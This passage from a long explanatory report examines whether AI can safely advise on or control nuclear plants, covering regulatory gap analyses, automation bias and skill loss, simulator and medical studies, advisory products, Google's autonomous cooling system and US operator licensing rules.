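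The paper also states that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance. The formula for n applies only if the tests are representative and the system stays the same, and the regulators doubt that developers can establish this for AI. They therefore expect reliability to come from the surrounding equipment, and ask owners to understand how the AI could fail, monitor it for drift, and plan how a person would take control and hand it back.

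For an AI aid in a control room, they expect the owner to start with existing standards for control rooms and software, identify where these do not fit, and find ways to deal with the remaining risk. They do not expect international standards for AI in nuclear plants to be ready soon.

The NRC has looked for similar gaps in its own rules. In 2024 it published a review by the Southwest Research Institute of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The review found the framework generally sufficient but identified 71 guides with potential gaps. Nuclear Engineering International explains the eight categories of gaps.

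| Category | The potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person will do something that AI could do |
| Special computations | Guides do not explain well enough how to judge a calculation that uses AI |
| Pre-operational and initial testing | Lists of systems to test before operation may omit AI |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides protect the people in a control room, which might have no crew |
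| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people carry out routine checks; this category has the most guides |
| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guidance applies to AI but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve certain tasks for qualified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should train on controls that AI normally operates, or have a switch to take over |

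Most of the regulations require an action to be completed without specifying that a person must do it. This gives owners more freedom than they might expect, but the regulations don't specify what evidence would be enough. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, who leads the NRC's work on AI, called the regulations fairly flexible but said it was less straightforward to verify that people can explain and interpret what an AI system does.

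The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, on tests that cover rare events and on fail-safe design. A fail-safe system would detect inputs very different from its training data, detect abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. The trials of methods for detecting unfamiliar accidents showed that developers cannot yet build systems that detect unfamiliar inputs dependably.

An NRC working group took up the recommendations. According to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), the group favoured guidance for particular uses, such as online monitoring, and considered new regulations among the least desirable options. The group also acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers cannot easily tell whether a safety case is complete.

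Regulators have also practised on imaginary cases. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies at the NRC event asked for "regulatory sandboxes", in which they and the regulator could work through an AI proposal together. The UK had already run one. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that the sandbox's recommendations included introducing AI in phases and assuming that the training data is no longer adequate whenever an owner moves a system to a new operation.

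After a further UK project, ONR (2026) concluded that the industry could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing framework. It said it would share lessons on assurance and on how AI fits into existing safety cases. An international group has prepared a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026). These exercises help regulators and companies agree on what a good argument would look like, but they do not show that any particular controller is safe. A safety case is also easier to make for monitoring a plant than for controlling it.

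### Do operators have to meet the same standard?

Supporters of AI can reasonably object that nobody has proved human operators to be this reliable. The NRC once assumed that practised operators under early stress fail about once in 100 emergency actions, and owners don't require a crew to handle 299 emergencies without a mistake before it starts work. If AI must achieve a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 while people need only achieve 1 in 100, a plant could reject a controller that would make it safer.

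The objection is a good one where AI would take over a task from people. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery: a moderately dependable robot might often reduce the risk, because human surgeons are known to make mistakes. If crews fail at a task once in 100 attempts, a sensible minimum for AI would be about 300 representative tests without a failure. The objection does not apply where AI would replace a protection system, because AI should then be compared with fixed logic, which is much more reliable than a crew.

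Operators have to provide a different kind of evidence. They pass written and operating tests before they get a licence, and instructors then watch them deal with simulated faults. A simulator examination covers only a few events, so the examiner infers that someone who can trace one leak can probably trace a slightly different one. This is reasonable because psychologists and trainers have studied human strengths and weaknesses for decades. The same inference is riskier for a neural network. The networks in the Korean accident study did equally well on familiar accidents but very differently on an unfamiliar one.

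Different crews also make different mistakes. Suppose a storm causes the same unusual disturbance at ten reactors, and each crew has a 1 in 100 chance of mishandling it. If the crews err independently, the chance that at least one mishandles it is about 10%, but the chance that two or more do is only 0.4%. Now suppose that ten copies of one AI model control the reactors, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of having a flaw that this disturbance exposes. If the copies receive nearly identical readings, there is a 1% chance that all ten mishandle the disturbance at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a grid can replace the output of one reactor far more easily than that of ten.

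Human crews are not fully independent either. At Halden, the same false valve indication misled all seven crews that saw it. A shared model also has some advantages. Fifty copies in continuous use would accumulate 30,000 hours of experience in 25 days, if the plants were similar enough for the hours to count together. Once developers found a flaw, they could correct it in every copy, whereas the lesson of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

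The corrected version, however, would have little evidence of its safety, and installing it everywhere at once would expose every plant to any new mistake. Owners could reduce this risk by updating one plant first and waiting before updating the rest. They could also use different models at different plants, though each model would then accumulate operating experience more slowly.

Accountability is harder to express as a probability. An operator can lose her licence, and investigators can ask her what she saw and why she acted. This gives her a personal reason to take care and helps others learn from her mistakes, though it does not make her reliable. An AI system has nothing to lose, and its logs may record what it did but not why. The three regulators note that when a machine shares in decisions, it may be unclear whether a person is responsible for the machine's actions. The owner would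 still have to show that the plant was safe, so it would need staff who understood the controller well enough to defend its use and to recognise when to switch it off.

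## If AI only advises, does the human still decide?

A plant owner who cannot show that an AI controller is safe enough might let AI recommend actions and leave operators to approve and carry them out. This is Level 2 on the NRC's scale, and the operators formally keep all their authority. But the right to reject advice protects the plant only if operators can tell when the advice is wrong, and relying on advice may weaken that ability.

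Even good advice changes what operators do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room. The tool offers operators a set of plans for relieving network congestion. Operators still choose a plan and carry it out, but before they had the tool, they also came up with the possible actions themselves. If the best action is missing from the list, they may now be less likely to think of it.

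### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. They leave people the tasks they could not automate, which usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that operators no longer practise because of it. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, whereas beginners make it swing above and below the target. Skill fades without use, so operators who have only watched for years may control the process like beginners. When it starts to swing, they will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own action. Operators usually have to take over because something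 has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running.

Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time relied on the knowledge of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

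Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. This applies less to nuclear control rooms, where Mumaw and colleagues found that operators had too many changes to follow. Her stronger objection is that a person has "an impossible task" in judging whether a computer's decisions are right if the owner installed it because it makes better decisions than people.

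Bainbridge applied the argument to advice as well. Operators who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly and in a less coordinated way than those who work out the actions themselves. They also get no practice in thinking the problem through. In an experiment she cites, people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. Her five-page paper rests more on reasoning than on experiments, so later researchers had to test how far its claims hold.

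### Automation bias, the out-of-the-loop problem and loss of skill

Bainbridge's argument covers several problems that need different remedies. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect a single decision by a skilled, alert person. An operator might isolate the wrong steam generator because an aid named it, or miss a leak because the aid raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the display and whether people have to answer for the result.

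People who only watch an automated process lose track of what it is doing, perhaps within a shift, and may eventually lose skill. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Automatic control can also hide a fault. For example, if a controller keeps adding water to make up for a small leak, the water level stays normal until the controller can no longer keep up.

People can also lose skill when they stay closely involved but get help with the difficult part. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*, reports a study of doctors who had used AI to find abnormalities during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and about 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes may explain part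 of the fall. The result is still a warning for plants, because these doctors kept doing the examinations themselves. Operators diagnose faults much less often, so they would get less practice even without AI.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if a machine does more of a task or takes over a later stage of it. The stages are collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation improved performance while the automation worked but made performance worse when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this result to taller trees falling harder when they are felled.

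For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation that runs from +1, if performance always rose with automation, to −1, if it always fell. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, not by how much. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

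Six experiments compared automation that only interprets information with automation that also chooses an action. The averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that the risk rises sharply when an aid recommends what to do as well as describing the plant's condition, even though a person still takes the action in both cases. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence.

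Licensed nuclear crews did not show the same pattern when Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had them carry out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator for *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers did not observe the expected effects on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

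| | Pooled experiments (2014) | Nuclear simulator experiment (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students in all but four of the 18 experiments | Licensed crews, eight in each condition |
| Task | Varied, with few realistic workplaces | Testing a plant's pressure relief system with a computerised procedure |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant, while the automation kept working |
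| Measure of awareness | Varied, including questions about the current situation and errors that suggested people had lost track of it | Whether operators knew which readings were most important |
| Measure of routine performance | Yes, in 16 experiments | No |

The most important difference is that the computerised procedure in the nuclear experiment did not itself fail. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, as Wickens and colleagues argue. They also object that an operator can know a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open, and that eight crews may be too few to reveal an effect. The operators' ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

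In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still conclude that there is little evidence for the trade-off in complex work. They had already questioned, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, whether the existing data on human performance were suitable for making design decisions about such work. A study of rail control by Balfe et al., *Impact of Automation*, gives them some support. It found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

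The nuclear experiment is a good reason not to assume that licensed crews would behave like students, but it is not evidence that they would notice when an aid was wrong. An NRC research programme collects data from novices, licensed operators and former operators on nuclear tasks. Giving all these groups the same wrong advice would help show how much training and experience protect people against it.

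### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Control-room trials of AI aids have often tested whether an aid helps, but not whether people notice its mistakes. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had procedures on a screen. The other also had a suggestion box that gave a short version of the right procedure and displayed the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. This comparison can show how much good advice helps, but it can't measure the harm from bad advice. In work on a similar aid in a simulated control room, operators performed better and had a lower workload, but they became less aware of the situation as they came to rely on the guidance.

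*Managing the unexpected* (2025) also used a formaldehyde plant simulator, with four kinds of support. It examined whether ordinary records of the process and of operators' actions, without data from eye trackers or other wearable equipment, could predict how well operators would respond. A plant owner might use such records to check whether operators accept advice without opening the displays that could contradict it.

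Medical researchers have done more to test deliberately wrong advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 medical professionals made decisions about simulated emergencies with an AI aid whose recommendations were right only 75% of the time. They knew it could make mistakes but not how often. They still made more correct decisions with the aid's information and recommendations than with no AI, so advice can be useful without being perfect. But the researchers placed the wrong recommendations in borderline cases, whereas an aid in a plant could also be badly wrong about an unfamiliar fault.

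An experiment with 28 pathology experts measured how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their overall accuracy, but they also gave up correct estimates for wrong ones after bad advice, at a rate of about 7%. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice with

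w = |second estimate − first estimate| / (|second estimate − advice| + |second estimate − first estimate|)

An expert who first says 30%, is advised 60% and settles on 50% has moved 20 of the 30 percentage points toward the advice, which gives a w of 20/30, or 0.67. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. Researchers could use the same measure for a crew's estimate of a leak rate.

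Euronews (2024) reports a chest X-ray study in which reviewers' accuracy differed much more between correct and incorrect AI advice. When the AI highlighted the areas behind its diagnosis, reviewers were right 92.8% of the time if the AI was right and 23.6% if it was wrong. When it showed similar past cases instead, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%. Some of this difference may arise because the AI erred on harder X-rays, and the figures do not show how accurate reviewers would have been without help.

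Trying harder may not solve the problem. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published by AI Frontiers, describes experiments in which nurses did not reliably recognise when an AI system's predictions were wrong. The predictions seemed to change how the nurses thought about the patient. The researchers did not think the nurses were being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

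A doctor usually sees many patients and can misjudge one without misjudging the rest, whereas a control-room crew works together on one plant and has written procedures for an emergency. Researchers can therefore use the medical results to decide what to look for in a control-room trial, but not to predict its error rate.

### A wrong diagnosis and one instrument that disagrees

Suppose a tube breaks in steam generator B of a pressurised-water reactor, and reactor coolant leaks into the steam side. The coolant pressure and the pressuriser level slowly fall. The advisory system wrongly reports a leak into the containment building, with 97% confidence. The containment readings are still normal, but they could also be normal early in a small leak into the building. Only the radiation monitor on the steam line from generator B reads high.

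The crew could easily decide that 97% outweighs one instrument. But suppose that only these two faults are possible, and that the advisory system did not use the radiation monitor. Suppose also that the monitor reads high in 95% of tube leaks and, by mistake, in 1% of containment leaks. If the 97% is accurate, the probability of a tube leak given the high reading is

(0.03 × 0.95) / (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.01) = 75%

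The crew should therefore suspect the steam generator, even though the system puts the probability of a containment leak at 97%. If the system is right only 80% of the time when it gives a figure of 97%, the probability of a tube leak rises to 96%. If the monitor reads high by mistake in 10% of containment leaks, the probability of a tube leak falls to 23%. The right decision depends on which readings the system used and how reliable the monitor is. Operators may know from experience that a particular monitor misreads, and the advisory system may not have that information.

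How the advice reaches the crew could affect what they do. The predictions in the table are based on the medical experiments and similar work elsewhere, not on trials with licensed crews.

| What the crew sees | What they would probably do |
|---|---|
| "Containment leak, 97%", as soon as the alarms sound | Look for signs of a containment leak and suspect the radiation monitor |
| The same message after they have diagnosed a tube leak | Discuss the disagreement, though some crews would change their minds |
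| The same message after they have wrongly diagnosed a containment leak | Become more confident and stop looking for other explanations |
| The radiation reading first, then both possible faults with the evidence for and against each | Check for radiation in the condenser exhaust before choosing |

Researchers call it false confirmation when an AI system agrees with a person's mistake and makes it harder to correct. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports that pathologists showed this effect, but that time pressure weakened it. Hurrying may therefore not always make a crew more likely to follow bad advice, but it would leave them less time to check the condenser exhaust.

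Emergency procedures would give the crew some protection, because they normally include a check for radiation on the steam side. But the crew could still do the check and explain the result away. Half of the Halden crews were too slow to isolate a damaged steam generator when the usual signs were hidden, even though they had been given no wrong advice.

### Showing the evidence before the conclusion

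An advisory system could show the crew the falling pressure, the normal containment readings and the high radiation reading before it names a fault, so they have a chance to form their own view. But it matters which evidence the system shows. The highlighted areas in the X-ray study did not protect reviewers from wrong diagnoses, perhaps because they made the AI's reasons look convincing. A crew would learn more from a list of the readings that do not fit the diagnosis and those the system did not use.

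Simple software could help find the contradictions. Nuclear News reports that participants in an international nuclear project suggested checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models. In the example, one rule would be enough: if steam-line radiation is high, the system must show a tube leak as a possibility.

The system could also direct the crew's attention without recommending an action. Knowledge at Wharton distinguishes signals about where to look from signals about what to do. A message to check steam generator B, for example, would leave the diagnosis to the crew. But they would lose time whenever a full recommendation would have been right, which could matter in a fast transient.

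### Asking for the crew's diagnosis first

If operators have to enter a diagnosis before they can see the AI's, they keep practising diagnosis, and the owner gets a record of every disagreement. But they may not stick to a correct diagnosis when the AI's differs. Lab Manager describes an experiment in which people identified targets in a simulated drone attack and then received AI advice that was in fact random. When the advice contradicted their answer, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. About 70% of their first answers were right, but only about 50% of their final ones.

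Those people never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless. A crew that knew an aid's record might be better at resisting its bad advice. A plant owner could also require operators to name the reading that changed their minds. In the tube-leak example, they would have to explain why they no longer believed the radiation monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this kind of slow, deliberate thinking among possible remedies.

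According to the same publication, people's early experience with a system strongly affects how they use it later. New users should therefore see some of its typical mistakes in their first training sessions, before they learn to accept its answers. Asking operators for a diagnosis first works best for slow faults, since they should not have to type one before stopping a rapid loss of coolant.

### Practising without the aid

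Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. A reactor owner would probably choose the simulator, but could switch off a diagnostic aid on some ordinary shifts without changing how the plant runs. Comparing the crews' diagnoses with and without the aid over several years would also show whether they were losing skill.

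A good aid makes this practice more necessary. If a crew asks for 20 diagnoses a year and the aid is wrong in 1% of cases, the crew will meet a mistake about once every five years, so checking will usually seem like a waste of time. Instructors can include wrong advice in simulator sessions so that crews learn how the aid fails and how to recognise a contradiction. Adding false advice to the real system would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it, as Bainbridge warned about artificial computer failures.

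Simulator practice cannot prepare a crew for a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. The most successful automation may require the most spending on operator training, because it gives operators the least experience.

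### Blocking risky steps

An interlock can prevent an action regardless of what the crew or the AI believes, so unlike the other remedies, it does not rely on anyone noticing a mistake. At Three Mile Island, an interlock that kept the emergency pumps running would have protected the core even though the operators had misdiagnosed the problem.

But a block can also stop people from correcting a bad instruction. In the 1994 simulator study, most crews rightly skipped procedure steps that would have cut off the feedwater again. Software that forced them to follow the procedure would have made the emergency worse. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally against treating variation in what people do as a defect. It argues that common safety measures work only because people adapt them.

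An AI system that can block an operator's action no longer only advises, which changes who is in charge. Such blocks are best suited to actions that would be dangerous in almost any plant state, and the owner needs to decide who can override them.

### NuHF-Claw

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for digital nuclear control rooms that combines advice with restrictions on the AI. One program matches written procedures to the buttons and displays on the operator's screens. Another simulates the operator's attention and memory to predict how long a task will take and where confusion is likely. A language model estimates the chance of human error from the circumstances. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. The system may help with minor tasks, such as finding the right screen, if the risk is low, but if the risk is high it can only make suggestions, which the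 operator must approve.

The researchers tried it with graduate students on a full simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another. Six fits better, because the researchers collected about three hours of data in sessions of 20 to 40 minutes. The students carried out shutdown procedures, with a reward for speed to create some pressure.

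The system identified the starting fault, a lost electrical connection to the generator. Xiao and colleagues report that the system's predictions of task times closely matched the students' recorded actions, and that its workload estimates agreed with the students' questionnaire answers. These results support the model of the operator, but only for a few students on familiar procedures. The paper reports no trial with licensed crews, no comparison of decisions with and without the system, and no test of whether the students would reject wrong advice. Estimating the error risk for a complex situation could take up to 150 seconds, which is too slow for some transients.

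Bainbridge's concern also applies to the safety gate, which requires human approval when the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake. That is when the operator's approval is least reliable. A less busy colleague might be a better person to ask, since the system estimated a workload score of about 56 for the busiest operator but only 33 and 37 for the other two. A trial could test this by giving licensed crews the wrong containment-leak diagnosis and comparing how often the busiest operator and a less busy colleague reject it.

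## How far can advisory use expand over time?

NuHF-Claw would adjust the AI's role from minute to minute, but plant owners are more likely to change it over years. They buy a tool, get used to it, and then give the next tool a little more to do, so no single purchase has to look like a decision to let AI run the plant.

Suppose a bearing in a feedwater pump is starting to wear. An AI system could help in six ways, each leaving less for people to do.

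| Step | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Finds reports of similar wear at other plants | Notice the problem, work out the cause and deal with it |
| Monitoring | Reports that the pump's vibration is rising | Work out the cause and deal with it |
| Diagnosis | Names the bearing as the likely cause | Check the diagnosis and choose a response |
| Recommended action | Proposes switching to the spare pump | Accept or reject the proposal, then switch the pumps |
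| Action with consent | Switches the pumps once an operator approves | Approve or refuse |
| Supervised closed-loop control | Switches the pumps by itself | Watch, and take over if necessary |

Action with consent falls between the NRC's Levels 2 and 3, because a person approves the action but a machine carries it out. A system that acts unless someone objects within 30 seconds is much closer to closed-loop control than one that waits for an answer, because an operator who is busy with another alarm has in effect approved the action.

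### Searching documents

Most of the AI now in American nuclear plants is at the first step. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that suppliers had offered AI to nearly all 94 US reactors that year, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes the report at length, describes two suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn. Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August, and Nuclearn says it has more than 65 US partners. Their products help staff search records, find out how someone solved an earlier problem and complete paperwork for the regulator. According to Spectrum, the language models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

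Atomic Canyon (2026) describes NIVA as having two parts. One answers questions using industry documents and cites the records it used. The other searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* adds that the company trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. A related product, Neutron, connects the same tools to one station's procedures and maintenance history.

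Better searching could make plants safer. The relief valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a warning of the Three Mile Island accident, but nobody passed the lesson on to other operators. An assistant like NIVA could show a report of such an incident to an engineer at another plant, if someone had put it in the shared records and the engineer thought to ask.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object to treating paperwork as a harmless place to start using AI. They argue in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that nuclear licensing is a process of reasoning about safety, which the documents record. An engineer who writes a report on a sluggish valve has to decide whether the valve would still work in an accident. If AI drafts the report and she signs it, the plant may have a report without anyone having thought that question through.

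This objection is more convincing for some uses than for others. Plants record problems ranging from cracked pavement to reactor faults, and little is lost if software fills in the form for the pavement. The owner could let AI find the evidence and format the report, but have the engineer write the judgement about the valve herself.

### From search to diagnosis

NIVA is due to expand into troubleshooting. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, is leading work on a third module for "AI-assisted problem diagnosis and resolution" (EPRI 2026). EPRI had scheduled the module for the second quarter of 2026, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot planned for later in the year.

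Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about plant operation, because of the regulations and the risk. He thinks people will be involved in running plants for a very long time, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. A troubleshooting assistant would fit that view, but it could still influence operating decisions. Bye's warning applies to such an assistant, which can become part of the control loop once a control room relies on its answers during an event.

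Nuclearn has already expanded beyond document work. In July 2026 it launched Equipment AI, which combines live instrument data with operators' logs, repair orders and design documents. Nuclearn (2026) says the product helps staff diagnose equipment faults and manage alarms in real time, and that it is "already live at several nuclear plants". The company reports faster diagnosis but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

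This is hard to reconcile with Spectrum's statement that the models are kept away from operations, unless "operations" means only the controls. Nuclearn describes Equipment AI as a tool for engineers, but an engineer who tells the control room that an alarm is a nuisance affects how the crew runs the plant. In August the company also announced plans to use training simulator data for several new products, including "AI-assisted operator decision support". Nuclearn (2026) gives no date for this product, which would move the company from diagnosis towards recommending actions.

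### How PRO-AID finds a faulty instrument

PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory, finds faults by comparing instrument readings with physics equations that should hold when the plant is working properly, rather than by learning what each fault looks like. It uses language models only to explain the results and to help with setup.

Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, tested it on a loop of liquid sodium at Argonne. The loop has a heat exchanger in which hot sodium on its way to a filter warms the cooler sodium coming back. If the flow is the same on both sides and little heat escapes, the hot side should cool by as much as the cold side warms. In simplified form, the program calculates

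r = (T_hot,in − T_hot,out) − (T_cold,out − T_cold,in)

The value r, called a residual, should stay close to zero. The facility's operators added a false 10°C to the reading for T_hot,out, which in this formula would change r to −10. An error in any of the four temperatures would change r, so r alone would not identify the bad reading.

PRO-AID therefore calculates several residuals from different sets of instruments, and sometimes replaces a reading with a value worked out from the others. Five residuals moved away from zero about a minute after the operators introduced the error. All five used the false reading, but one did not use the thermometer on the hot side's inlet, so a fault in that thermometer would not have moved that residual. The program correctly identified the faulty instrument by comparing which residuals had moved and which had not.

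GPT-4 then explained the diagnosis and answered questions about it, but its explanations were less convincing than the diagnosis. It reported that the readings from a healthy thermometer nearby were becoming less consistent, then correctly concluded that the thermometer was working normally. An operator who read that reasoning could have suspected a second fault.

One planted error in a sodium loop is a small test, but Argonne National Laboratory has also used PRO-AID on data from two US nuclear utilities and in studies with operators on a full plant simulator. The laboratory says the program does not need a list of possible faults, which would avoid a weakness of the classifiers that had to choose between faults A, B and C. It also says the program recalibrates itself as the plant changes. This is useful when a pump wears normally, but the owner would need to check that the program does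 not also adjust to a slow leak.

PRO-AID had not reached a commercial nuclear plant by April 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* (2025). Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* describes related work with the NRC, in which researchers are testing an AI system at an experimental facility and taking it through a full regulatory review. This work could show plant owners what evidence a regulator would want before the system is used in a control room.

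### Ten minutes' warning in a refinery

Oil refineries have moved faster. Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, developed the Experion Operations Assistant to warn operators of trouble before alarms sound. TotalEnergies tried it at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reports that the assistant forecast five potential events, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

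Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives a shorter average warning time of 5 to 10 minutes for pilots by TotalEnergies and Chevron. Either warning time would be valuable to an operator who only needs to adjust a valve. But neither account gives the number of missed events or false warnings. Even if the Port Arthur assistant caught all five events in the pilot, that is a small sample. A system that misses 45% of events would still catch five in a row about one time in 20, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

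Operators who act on every forecast cannot learn which ones were right, because their actions may prevent the predicted alarm. The owner could avoid this by hiding the assistant's forecasts from operators at first and comparing the forecasts with the alarms that sounded. Operators would get no help during that period, but the owner would learn how far to trust the warnings.

Honeywell is already planning for systems that do more than advise. Automation World's *Autonomous Asset Optimization?* reports a talk in which Omar Sayeed, a Honeywell manager, described a progression from predicting maintenance needs to acting autonomously. One of his examples was a sensor that calibrates itself. Every system that uses the sensor's readings would depend on that calibration being right. In October 2026 the company announced Forge Cognition, a platform for buildings and industrial sites. According to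 Honeywell (2026), customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time. If the mode is only a setting, a site could go from advice to control without buying or installing anything.

### How Google's cooling system went from advice to control

Google's data centres are the best-known case of a company moving AI from advice to direct control of large equipment. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past readings of temperatures, power and pump speeds to predict how different settings would affect energy use. At this stage the AI recommended changes to the settings, and operators checked the recommendations and made the changes.

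Two years later Google let the AI change the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators had found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of many possible actions and chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety limits.

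Google surrounded the AI with safeguards:

- The system discarded actions if it had low confidence in its predictions.
- It checked each remaining action against limits that the operators had set.
- The local control system checked the instruction again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.
- If the AI lost its connection or broke a limit, ordinary rule-based control took over.
- Operators could leave AI control whenever they wanted.

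Google also kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, even though this meant smaller savings. By Google's own figures, savings rose from about 12% at the start to about 30% after roughly nine months, as the system collected more data.

A reactor could have most of the same safeguards, and PUR-1 had some of them when it received commands from Idaho. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that the engineers describe the test as the first US experiment to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. But a reactor lacks other conditions that made Google's decision easier. If cooling fails in a data centre, the company can stop the heat by switching off the servers and move much of their work to another site, whereas a reactor keeps producing decay heat after shutdown.

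Google could also let the system improve while it was in use, whereas in a nuclear plant each retrained version would need new evidence of its safety. A data centre's owner bears most of the harm from a mistake, so it can decide for itself how much risk to take, but a nuclear plant also puts its neighbours at risk, which is one reason its owner needs a licence.

### Who may operate a reactor under US law

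American law distinguishes between giving advice about a reactor and operating it. The main conditions are in section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Only licensed operators and trainees they supervise may manipulate the controls, meaning equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and staff may use other equipment that could affect the power only with that operator's knowledge and consent.

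The rule does not forbid automatic control, since ordinary rod control systems are legal. An owner could argue that a learned controller is another automatic loop, which operators switch on and supervise. But operators know roughly what a conventional loop will do. It is less clear that they have knowingly consented to the later actions of a neural network, especially one that moves valves in ways they do not expect, as Yokogawa's did at first.

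Another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines whether the owner needs the NRC's approval before changing the plant or its procedures. The owner can make a change without approval if it does not alter the technical specifications and passes eight tests. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or of a malfunction in equipment important to safety. It also must not create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed.

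A document search tool would normally pass easily, but a learned feedwater controller might not. The three regulators' paper states that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability, so the owner would struggle to show, by measuring the AI alone, that any increase in malfunctions was minimal. A simple limiter with fixed logic would make this easier to show. If one AI model replaced several separate controllers, the owner would also have to consider whether their functions could now all fail together, which the original safety analysis may have ruled out.

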